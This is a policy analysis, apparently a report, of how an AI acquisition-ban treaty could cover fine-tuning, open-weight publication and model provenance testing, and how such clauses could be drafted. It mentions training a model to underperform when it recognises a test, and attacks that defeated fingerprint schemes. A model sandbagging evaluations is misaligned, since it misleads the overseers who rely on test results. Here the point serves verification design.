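The lower limit makes sense because most of the computation has already gone into training the base model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. Both are over MIRI's limit for new models, but they are public, and a treaty could not undo their training. Under the draft, a state could add about 2 per cent to the training compute of either model.

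Two per cent is still a lot of fine-tuning. With a base model that uses 50 billion weights for each token, the limit allows

10²³ / (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 330 billion tokens

and a state need not report the first 33 billion. The Stanford experiment with 1,000 distilled examples took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the reporting threshold. DeepSWE would have needed a report but would have been allowed.

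Like any fixed threshold, this one becomes looser as methods improve, though the draft lets the treaty's technical body lower it. Drafters would also have to apply the threshold to the total compute of successive runs on the same model, because eleven runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP come to almost 10²⁴.

A state can improve a model without training it by giving it better software tools, letting it work longer on each problem, or supplying documents with the question. Supplying documents could restore some of what the filtered biology models lacked. The draft's definition of a training run doesn't cover these methods because it includes only processes that change the weights.

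### The European test for modifiers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and, for the most capable models, assessing serious risks. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 say when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For Kimi K2.5 that would be

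5.8 × 10²⁴ / 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, it instead uses a third of the Act's general threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk (the Act's term for its most capable class) and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

| Further training of an open model | Computation | MIRI's draft | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's 1,000 examples | About 10¹⁹ FLOP | No report | Not a provider |
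| DeepSWE | About 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Report, then allowed | Not a provider |
| 10²⁴ FLOP added to Kimi K2.5 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Not a provider |
| 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP added to Kimi K2.5 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Provider |

Almost all current fine-tuning falls below the European threshold, as the Commission acknowledged. That is reasonable for deciding who writes the documentation, and it spares thousands of small companies the work, but the threshold would fail as an acquisition ban. Setting it as a fraction of the base model's training compute also has the wrong effect in a ban, because a state could add more training to a larger, more capable model before the test applied.

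### A test of the resulting model

A capability test, like the result test for distillation, would assess only the finished model. It would cover a fine-tuning run that used little compute and had a large effect on capability, but not one that used a lot of compute to teach a model Icelandic.

How far an open model appears to lag behind closed ones depends on who tests it and how. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but only models from nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks with many steps. A treaty that drew the line at six months would have classed it as a frontier model on the first tests and as a lawful one on the second. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to maximise their performance.

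A state could get around a limit on a model's general test score by training the model to do badly when it recognises a test, or by stopping a little below the limit and using better software tools to make up the difference. The limit would also miss a model that is mediocre at most things and exceptional at one. If the treaty's parties fear hacking or weapons design in particular, they would need separate limits for those fields.

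The more serious weakness of the capability test is that inspectors can apply it only to a model they know about. A computation limit at least gives them something to look for in a data centre. The capability test therefore defines the breach, while a computation threshold determines when a state must allow inspections.

### What an inspector could see

Small fine-tuning runs leave almost no evidence. Sixteen H100s, the most MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites, draw about 22 kilowatts with their servers and cooling, and would fit in the server room of an ordinary office building. The state doesn't need a foreign supplier or a licence, and it doesn't have to export data. As with a secret gift, there is no victim to complain. The technical checks that Baker and colleagues propose exclude activity on this scale, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users.

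The size of the best open models makes them slightly harder to fine-tune on unmonitored chips. MIRI's limit on those chips also covers their memory, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at half a byte each it needs 1,400 gigabytes and would not fit. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each could run in that memory, but training all its weights would take several times as much. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory than full training.

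A programme like Moonshot's would be easier to notice. It requires many chips, many engineers and a supply of tasks with checkable answers, so inspectors might detect it through power meters, interviews and informers. They could reasonably hope to find a state that was training an open model up to the frontier, but not one that had only removed the model's refusals or improved it in a single field.

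Tests may link the state's fine-tuned model to a known base model if the state makes it public. If the state keeps it inside a ministry, the last practical chance to act is before the base model is published.

Release is much easier to observe than fine-tuning. Few developers can produce a model within six months of the frontier, and they usually announce it. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. Until then, customers could use the model only through Moonshot's own services, and the company could still have withheld the weights. A treaty could require a review between announcement and publication, though twelve days would be short for one.

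The reviewers should test the model after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because a restricted state will not use the model as released. The fine-tuning should use at least as much computation as the state could use unobserved. Under MIRI's draft that would be 10²² FLOP, about 800 times what the biology experiment used.

### Publication as a transfer

If an AI treaty copied Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a supplier would promise not to transfer frontier models to "any recipient whatsoever". A developer that publishes weights, though, puts them on a server for anyone to copy. The developer could argue that a transfer needs two parties who deal with each other, and that publishing a model is more like publishing a book. American export law has long left published information largely uncontrolled, and the 2025 rule on model weights exempted open weights.

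The opposite reading seems better. "Any recipient whatsoever" does not require the supplier to know who the recipient is, and Shaker takes it to include private persons. Each download also fits both dictionary senses of "transfer", since a copy moves from one place to another and the downloader gets full possession and control of it. It would be odd to bar a supplier from giving its weights to one restricted state but allow it to give them to all restricted states at once.

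A prosecutor might instead cite Article I's ban on helping others "in any way" to manufacture or otherwise acquire the object. This would cover publishing a base model that is below the frontier at the time but that a state then fine-tunes past it. However, the ban would then be far too broad, because almost any open model, textbook or programming tool helps somebody to build a better model. Neither argument is reliable enough, so a treaty meant to restrict publication should do so explicitly.

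The treaty also needs to settle what the restricted state is responsible for. A ministry that downloads the model is probably in breach, because it has either received the model or "otherwise acquired" it. But a private company or a student in the same country may have downloaded it too, and a government cannot realistically stop every such download, so the duty has to rest mainly on the publisher.

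A rule against publication would depend on China's participation at least as much as on that of the United States. On Raschka's figures, if every Chinese developer had stopped publishing before K3.1 Pro and its Chinese rivals appeared, restricted states would have had Ergo at best and would have been about 177 days behind the frontier instead of 93. If only American developers had stopped, the best available model would not have changed.

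### The case for open release

Open weights have advantages that no API can match. According to AISI, an organisation can run the model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it without fear that a provider will change or withdraw it. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own. Open models tend to be cheaper too. One long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

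These advantages would matter more under an acquisition ban. A restricted state would depend on foreign companies for its best AI, and the American order of June 2026 showed how quickly such access can end. The nuclear treaty offers non-nuclear states peaceful technology in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. Open models somewhat behind the frontier would be an obvious equivalent for AI, and without them perhaps few states would sign.

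Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. But the same ability helps attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders gain most if they have the ability first, so AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare.

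That favours delaying publication over forbidding it. Suppliers could publish a model once it was a fixed time behind the frontier, after a review of what fine-tuning might add. The delay would have to allow for that addition:

effective gap = delay − gain from further training

If Moonshot's 127 days are a fair upper estimate for a well-equipped state, a one-year delay would leave that state about 238 days behind. Suppliers would have to wait about sixteen months to keep it a full year behind.

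## Testing where a model came from

If inspectors find a powerful model on a ministry's servers in a restricted state, they need to know how the ministry got it. This holds even under a ban based on the result, because a supplier may have sold the model or a foreign host may have provided the chips. If the model falls just short of the frontier, its origin may also be the best evidence that the state was trying to acquire a frontier model.

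Traces of a break-in or a supplier's customer records may already point to one route of acquisition. A provenance test compares the model itself with a possible source to estimate whether one came from the other. Its hit rate is the share of real descendants it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unrelated models it flags. Both rates depend heavily on whether inspectors have the model's weights or can only send it questions.

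### Comparing the weights

The most reliable tests compare the two models' weights. Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights even if they use the same data, and later fine-tuning usually changes those weights only slightly.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this. Each layer of a model has thousands of hidden units, small components whose numbering is arbitrary. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 7 still resembles unit 7 of the original. In an independent model, the closest match could be any unit. The test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and measures how well the pairs follow the numbering. For independent models every arrangement is equally likely, so the chance that all the numbers agree is

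with 5 units: 1 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1 in 120

with 10 units: about 1 in 3.6 million

and practically zero with thousands. The test gives a p-value, the probability that two independent models would match at least this well by luck.

Zhu's team compared 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values close to zero. One of the models was Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. As a control, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts. Of the 16 p-values for that pair, one fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

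A state could defeat this test by renumbering the units, which changes none of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. In many models each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model works only if both keep the same numbering. The second version matches the units twice, once with each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no exact false-alarm rate, but its results behaved like true p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It also recognised a copy after the researchers had retrained one of the copy's components from scratch.

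*Spanner* (2026) describes another test that can compare models with different architectures. Given a random related pair and a random unrelated pair, it scores the related pair as closer about 99.6 per cent of the time. For 101 models on Hugging Face, the test's results disagreed with the listed parent in two cases.

Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose two parents have the values 0.2 and 0.6 at one position and the merged model has 0.3. If a is the first parent's share, then

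0.3 = 0.2a + 0.6(1 − a), so a = 0.75

The calculation proves nothing at a single position, so *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) repeats it at about half a million. For one merge with a published recipe, it recovered each parent model's share to within 0.011.

They also compared 15 public models with 8 possible parents each. Of the 120 pairs, 13 were real, and their tool found all 13 without a false alarm among the other 107. That is a good result from a small sample. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 2.8 per cent would still get through 107 comparisons without an error about one time in twenty:

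0.972¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05

A supplier may not want to give inspectors its weights for such a comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir store a fingerprint instead of the full weights. It is a set of samples and summary figures that compresses to about 1.5 megabytes. Suppliers could register a fingerprint of each frontier model, although inspectors would have to check that the fingerprint came from the real model.

Weight comparison cannot detect distillation, because none of the teacher's weights pass to the student. It also cannot distinguish a stolen copy from one the state bought, since the two files are identical.

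### Sending questions

If the state refuses to hand over the weights, inspectors may still be able to query the model. Tracing a model's origin from its answers is harder than from its weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that much of the information in the weights is lost when the model computes an answer.

Before release, an owner can plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a strange reply to a secret prompt. If a suspect model later gives the same reply to that prompt, the match is hard to explain by chance. However, the owner must have planted the fingerprint before the theft, and a thief who learns the prompt can block it. Fingerprints often survive ordinary fine-tuning, but in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated all ten recent schemes they attacked while keeping the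 models useful.

Other tests look for similarities that nobody planted. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on descendants of six open models. Some descendants had new instructions or paraphrased inputs, while others had been fine-tuned, merged or quantized, which means their weights were stored less precisely. The table gives the share of descendants that each test identified when it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of unrelated models.

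| Test | Access to the suspect | Three reasoning models | Three standard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of weights (HuRef) | Weights | 91–92% | 89–90% |
| Comparison of internal activity (REEF) | Weights | 73–92% | 49–90% |
| Probability of the answers under the source model (TOPF) | Queries | 89–93% | 54–100% |
| Prompts tuned to trigger a set reply (TRAP) | Queries | Did not work | 51–74% |
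| Answers to a few chosen questions (LLMmap) | Queries | 39–76% | 41–43% |
| Reaction to small changes in a question (ZeroPrint) | Queries | 39–41% | 43–52% |
| Statistical comparison of answers (MET) | Queries | 33–37% | 37–43% |

Yang and colleagues developed a method called TOPF, in which inspectors ask the suspect model ordinary questions. They then calculate how probable each token of its answers would have been under the source model and under several unrelated models. If the source model predicts the answers much better than the others do, the suspect probably descends from it. This works better than comparing the texts because a model words its answer differently each time, while the probabilities change less.

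TOPF's figures may be optimistic because they come from its inventors. Shao and colleagues had reported that their own method, ZeroPrint, clearly beat earlier query tests, but in this comparison it identified at most about half of the descendants. Even the weight tests missed about a tenth of them, so the perfect score in Zhu's experiment may not be typical.

### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's owner can use the order of its training data to test whether a suspect model descends from it. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model predicts examples from late in its training slightly better than examples from early on. The owner measures how well the suspect predicts examples from the owner's training data. If the suspect does better on the later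 examples, it probably descends from the owner's model, because an independent developer would not have used the same random order.

The effect is tiny but shows up over many examples. With a correlation of 0.01 between order and prediction, the strength of the signal in standard deviations is roughly

10,000 examples: 0.01 × √10,000 = 1

1,000,000 examples: 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10

Luck alone would produce a signal of 1 about one time in six, but a signal of 10 only about once in 10²³ tries.

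The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three with the weakest results, all small models, escaped detection but had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. For another model, the test still detected the order of the first pass through the data after a further 2.3 trillion tokens of training. But this took 256 million tokens of queries, which a state could easily refuse to answer.

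If inspectors have only text written by the suspect model, the owner can retrain copies of its own model on reshuffled data and see which version predicts the text best. A few hundred tokens may be enough for this test, but the retraining is expensive. In small experiments, the test stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1 per cent as many documents as were used in the original training.

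Both versions need the owner's training record, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles in it. Their experiments covered fine-tuning and the averaging of fine-tuned models, but not distillation.

### Traces of a teacher

To detect distillation, a supplier can watermark its answers. It uses a secret key to mark about half of the possible next tokens as green, and makes the model choose green ones slightly more often. Readers notice nothing, but a student trained on many such answers may pick up the preference. If 51 per cent of a student's tokens are green in a sample of 40,000, the signal is

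(0.51 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 40,000) = 4 standard deviations

which luck would produce about three times in 100,000.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) improves on this by using a stand-in student model to find the tokens that would teach the preference most effectively. With answers of the same quality on school mathematics problems, it reached a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the earlier method. One unrelated model in a hundred would still look at least as suspicious. Further training on other text would probably weaken the mark. The test also requires the supplier to have marked the answers before the state collected them.

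*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for models that handle images as well as text. The test needs no watermark. It checks whether a possible teacher model assigns higher probability to the suspect model's answers than unrelated models do. The test questions have to resemble those the distiller used, and an inspector may not know what those were.

### Resemblance without copying

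The main cause of false alarms is AI-written text from the web, which is in the training data of almost every new model. In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Distillation could explain that, but so could training on web pages that contained ChatGPT conversations.

Shared data can make unrelated models look more alike than related ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models sometimes behaved more alike than a model and its descendant. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Code Llama's outputs differed from those of its parent, Llama 2, more than the outputs of two unrelated models did.

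Tests based on random starting weights or the order of the data avoid this problem, since neither is on the web. But these tests only look for copied weights. To detect distillation, inspectors have to rely on resemblance or watermarks, and the web can contaminate both. If a supplier marked all its answers, an innocent developer's model might pick up the mark from public pages. Using a separate watermark key for each suspicious customer would help, because few of that customer's answers are likely to reach the web.

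### How much a positive result proves

A test with a 90 per cent hit rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate sounds convincing. Suppose, however, that before testing the inspectors think there is only a 5 per cent chance that the state copied a particular supplier's model. After a positive result, the probability is

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.0925 ≈ 0.49

As with the API accounts flagged for distillation, innocent cases are so common that the odds are only about even. If a second, independent test with the same error rates is also positive, the probability rises to

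0.486 × 0.90 / (0.486 × 0.90 + 0.514 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

Real tests are rarely independent. If the suspect learned a supplier's phrasing from the web, it may fool every test that looks at phrasing. Suppose the second test repeats 60 per cent of the first test's false alarms. The result is then

0.486 × 0.90 / (0.486 × 0.90 + 0.514 × 0.60) ≈ 0.59

so the second test has added much less than it seemed to. Inspectors would learn more by combining tests that fail for different reasons, such as one based on style and one based on the order of the training data.

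They also have to allow for the number of models they compare. If they test a suspect against 20 possible sources, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With p-values of 10⁻⁸ this hardly matters, and a mislabelled file becomes a more likely source of error than chance.

A negative result can also mislead. With the original figures, it would reduce the probability of copying from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But if the state has disguised the model so well that the test catches only 20 per cent of such copies, the probability falls only to about 4.2 per cent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a score for how weak the evidence is that a model descends from any model in a known set. The score may help an innocent developer, but the set would not include a stolen model that its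 owner had never disclosed.

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error, so their tool gives no firm verdict unless the probability of descent is at least 90 per cent. *AttnDiff* (2026) also warns of unjustified legal accusations and recommends human review of the results. Under a treaty, missing a real breach could be just as serious. A sensible compromise would let a probability of 49 per cent justify further questions but not a public accusation.

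### The Solar Open dispute

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seokhyun, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Upstage, a South Korean start-up, had copied its model Solar Open 100B from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Solar was competing in a government programme that required companies to train their own models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had found some of the two models' weights to be 96.8 per cent similar.

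The weights in question were scaling factors, which are mostly positive and close together in many models. Ko's measure, cosine similarity, gives a high score to almost any two lists of such numbers. Take the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9), which run in opposite directions:

(0.99 + 1.00 + 0.99) / (0.81 + 1.00 + 1.21) ≈ 0.99

After subtracting the average of 1.0 from every number, the lists become (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and their similarity is −1.

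Sionic AI later made the same correction in Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, and added two comparisons for reference.

| Pair of models | Raw similarity | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar thus looked no more like GLM than like an unrelated model. The correction removes the evidence against Solar but does not prove that Upstage trained it from scratch, because the comparison covered only about 190,000 of 100 billion weights.

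On 2 January, Upstage showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government and streamed the session online, Digital Today reported. Ko apologised the next day, but Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, lists the scrutiny of national AI projects among the issues that remained open. An audience cannot tell in an afternoon whether someone has forged a training log.

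In an earlier case that remained unresolved, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed in July 2025 that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that the group found a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the two models' weights, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. This is stronger evidence than Ko's figure because it includes a baseline. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch, and The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. No neutral party could rerun the analysis. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), also discusses Huawei's motives under American restrictions, but those motives have no bearing on whether the weights match.

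### Declared training histories

Upstage could answer the accusation within a day because it had kept its records. A treaty could require restricted states to keep similar records and to declare, for each large model, which chips they used and when, where the data came from, what code they ran, and which checkpoints they saved. A large model without such a history would be suspect, and inspectors could demand an explanation without first identifying its source.

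Some false histories would fail on simple arithmetic. If a ministry claimed to have trained a model like DeepSeek-R1 in four months on 100 H100s, inspectors could calculate that the necessary 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have taken

4 × 10²⁴ / (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁸ seconds

or more than three years. Chip-use monitoring would help to confirm that the declared chips had been available.

A more careful forgery requires a partial re-run. The inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints, start from the earlier one, and apply the declared code and data. They should arrive at the later checkpoint, apart from small rounding differences. Suppose the state has saved 1,000 checkpoints at regular intervals and faked 5 per cent of the segments between them. If the inspectors re-run 60 segments at random, they find at least one fake with a probability of about

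1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, that would take 6 per cent of the original computation, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do it in a week.

A random sample works badly if the state trains a real model for a while and then substitutes stolen weights, because only one of the 1,000 segments is false and the inspectors have a 6 per cent chance of choosing it. They should therefore also measure how far the weights move between checkpoints and re-run the segments with the largest changes.

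Distillation is harder to catch because the state did the training itself, so every segment would pass. Inspectors would have to find the evidence in the data. If a state claimed that hired experts had written the answers that came from a supplier's model, inspectors could ask for the contracts and speak to the experts.

Baker and colleagues also include partial re-running among their data-centre checks, and they list several unsolved problems. These include how to recognise code and data designed to fool the check, and where to do the re-running, since both sides must trust the machines not to leak anything. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computing infrastructure "a tall order". Inspectors must also confirm that the model in the record is the one the state uses. Security features in chips could help by showing that the same weights are running in both places, though Scher and Thiergart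 doubt that existing chips could withstand a capable state.

Honest developers may also lack a complete history. A small company may have deleted its checkpoints to save space, and models from before the treaty may have poor records. A missing history is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of copying. Suppose 80 per cent of states that copied a model could not produce a convincing history, and 10 per cent of those that did not copy one also could not. After one positive provenance test, a missing history would raise the probability of copying from 49 to about 88 per cent. This evidence would be more useful than another test of style because AI text on the web does not cause developers to lose their records.

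A state that has records of how its model was developed but refuses to show them deserves less sympathy than one that has no records. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make the refusal a breach, and that other states could presume that the state is hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Training histories can also protect a state from a false claim that its model derives from another. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers an adversary who copies a close relative of someone else's model and presents the copy as that model's parent. A supplier could do this to accuse a restricted state. All developers could guard against this by depositing a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the file) of each checkpoint as soon as they save it. The deposit dates would show which model existed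 first without revealing the weights.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can settle questions that testing the model cannot, such as whether it was obtained through espionage or a sale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify that nobody is doing banned research, and several would also work for checking where a model came from.

Whistleblowers come first among the mechanisms for finding secret projects. Scher's template is the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money may matter less than safety to someone who exposes a government's secret project, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

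Whistleblowing is more likely to expose secret training than theft, because training involves more people. If each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

10 people: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

200 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Loyalty and fear could make the real figures much lower. Requiring a history of how each model was trained also makes theft harder to hide, because a state that claims to have trained a stolen model needs engineers who will say they worked on it.

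Inspectors could interview those engineers separately. People who had spent months on a training run should remember the same failures and delays, and should be able to explain odd entries in the log. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. Scher suggests that the interviewees' own government might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect them from foreign inspectors, but might also frighten them into silence. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. Lie detectors would not solve this, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

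Documents are another check on what people say. Researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so a real project leaves records. Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used that right, probably in part because demanding an inspection is a serious accusation.

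Intelligence agencies may already have evidence of how a model arrived, such as an intercepted message about the sale. But other governments often cannot check such evidence, and the agencies may not want to reveal their sources. Such evidence is most useful for deciding whom inspectors should interview and which records they should request.

### The cost in secrecy

A full training history would show how a developer chose its data, which experiments failed and how the code works, which is most of what a competitor would want to know. An inspector who copied it would have the "data and methods" that a restricted state needs to train its own model, so careless inspections could create one of the routes that the treaty is meant to block.

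Suppliers, like restricted states, would have to give up secrets. To compare a suspect model with a closed one, inspectors need the supplier's weights or at least a fingerprint of them, and for the order test they need part of the supplier's training record. Suppliers could run some tests themselves and report only the results, but a restricted state would have little reason to trust its accuser's calculations.

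Scher suggests that an AI system could review the code and logs and report only possible violations. The inspectors would then have to make sure that the system had been given the real code and had not been manipulated. Scher also proposes permanent auditors, similar to the resident inspectors that American nuclear power stations have had since 1978. Auditors could read the records on site without taking copies, though they would still remember what they had read.

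Military models would be the most difficult case, because their training data may reveal what a state knows about its enemies. An exemption for them would be easy to abuse, since a ministry could call any stolen model military. A better rule would let the state withhold the contents of sensitive data at first, but still require chip records, dates and checkpoint hashes. If these were inconsistent, the inspectors could demand a re-run on machines that they and the state guarded jointly.

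## Writing the clause

Inspectors may find out exactly how a state got its model and still have no breach to report if the treaty's wording does not cover that route. A drafter can ban acquisition in general terms, list the forbidden routes, or do both. Older arms treaties contain several sets of verbs that a drafter could copy, and two International Court of Justice rulings show how differently a court may treat general terms.

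### The verbs in other treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) forbids its members to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) uses the same verbs in a different order. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), which no nuclear-armed state has joined, has the longest list of verbs. The table compares these three with the NPT and with MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence.

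| Treaty | Making or getting | Passing on or receiving | Keeping or using |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article II | Manufacture, otherwise acquire | Receive | Not named |
| Biological weapons | Develop, produce, otherwise acquire | Transfer | Stockpile, retain |
| Chemical weapons | Develop, produce, otherwise acquire | Transfer | Stockpile, retain, use |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire | Transfer, receive | Possess, stockpile, use, allow on own territory |
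| MIRI's draft, Article I | Develop | Not named | Deploy |

"Develop" covers a programme that has not yet produced anything. "Manufacture" is narrower, and negotiators in the nuclear talks argued about where it begins. A state that stopped a training run halfway would have broken a ban on developing models, but might not have broken a ban on manufacturing them.

The verbs that prohibit keeping a model apply to one the state already had when it joined, or one it received without knowing. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to report, secure and destroy any chemical weapons they discover after their first declaration. A similar rule would suit a ministry that finds stolen weights in software it bought.

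The main ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention does not mention receiving weapons, so a state that accepts a gift of nerve gas breaks it by "otherwise acquiring" the gas. The phrase therefore covers more there than in the NPT, which has a separate clause on receipt. This suggests that a ban on "otherwise acquiring" frontier AI could cover both the theft and the purchase of a complete model.

The 2017 United Nations treaty closes two gaps in the NPT. Its members may not seek help with *any* prohibited activity, so a state would breach the treaty just by asking another to help it steal a warhead. They also may not allow the "stationing, installation or deployment" of nuclear weapons on their territory. A similar ban for AI would prevent a state from hosting a sealed data centre, whoever controlled access to it.

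The most useful wording for an AI treaty is in the *Chemical Weapons Convention*'s definition of toxic chemicals, which covers them "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". A treaty could similarly define a frontier model as any model above a set level of ability, however it came about. It would then rely less on its verbs to cover every way of making or obtaining a model.

### "By any means" in MIRI's draft

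Under Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a party may not develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", or seek to do so. The phrase covers only developing and deploying, though it sounds broader than the wording of the older treaties. A state that stole a superintelligence and ran it would have deployed it, but one that only stored the stolen file would have neither developed nor deployed it. This gap matters little for MIRI's purpose, since nobody would be allowed to build a superintelligence that others could steal. An acquisition ban lets suppliers keep their models, so it also needs verbs that cover obtaining one.

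Article II of the draft assumes that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the limits on training and has no explicit authorisation. An accuser has to prove only the size of the run and the lack of authorisation. Under the NPT, an accuser has to show from the facts that an activity was aimed at a nuclear explosive.

That would avoid a lot of argument, but the draft gives the accused no explicit way to rebut the assumption. A university that trained a very large weather model without first getting one of the draft's exemptions for safe uses would count as pursuing superintelligence. A presumption that the state could rebut with evidence would be fairer and almost as useful.

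The presumption also depends entirely on the training limits. It would never apply to theft or purchase, which involve no training run, or to the many distillation runs that are too small. Articles I to X of the draft mention neither theft of weights nor distillation. Their requirements would still expose some distillation indirectly, because a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP has to show inspectors all its training data and use only approved methods.

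The draft is more explicit than the NPT about helping others. Its article on banned research forbids parties to assist such research, with examples including funding, hosting, teaching, publishing and providing chips. Scher and colleagues explain that the list should still apply when a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. An acquisition ban could borrow "hosting" and "publishing", because a supplier could plausibly deny that either counts as help under the NPT's vaguer wording.

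### How courts read general words

The main rule for interpreting treaties, Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), requires readers to interpret a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. According to the law firm Aceris Law, the convention's rules of interpretation are also customary international law, so they apply even to states that have not ratified the convention, such as the United States.

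Suppose a treaty forbids a state to "make or acquire" a frontier model, and a ministry improves a published model until it reaches the frontier. In ordinary language the ministry has acquired a frontier model, because it now has one and did not before. But alongside "make", "acquire" may mean only getting a finished frontier model from somebody else, and "make" may mean only building one from scratch, in which case the ministry would have done neither. The broader reading fits the treaty's purpose, which is to keep such models out of the state's hands. A state alleging a breach would probably win this argument, but might need years to do so.

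Lawyers also use a rule called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), under which general words that follow a list of specific ones cover only things like those on the list. If a lease forbids "dogs, cats and other animals", the landlord can probably object to a rabbit, but the tenant could argue that a goldfish is different. The Vienna Convention does not contain this rule, but courts can apply it as part of reading words in context.

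The rule makes the choice of examples important. In "steal, buy or otherwise acquire", both examples involve getting a finished model from its owner, so a state that distilled one could argue that the phrase did not apply. In "train, distil or otherwise acquire", both examples involve building a model, so a buyer could make the same argument. The NPT's "manufacture or otherwise acquire" has only one example, which is hardly enough to define a kind, and "otherwise" suggests means other than manufacture.

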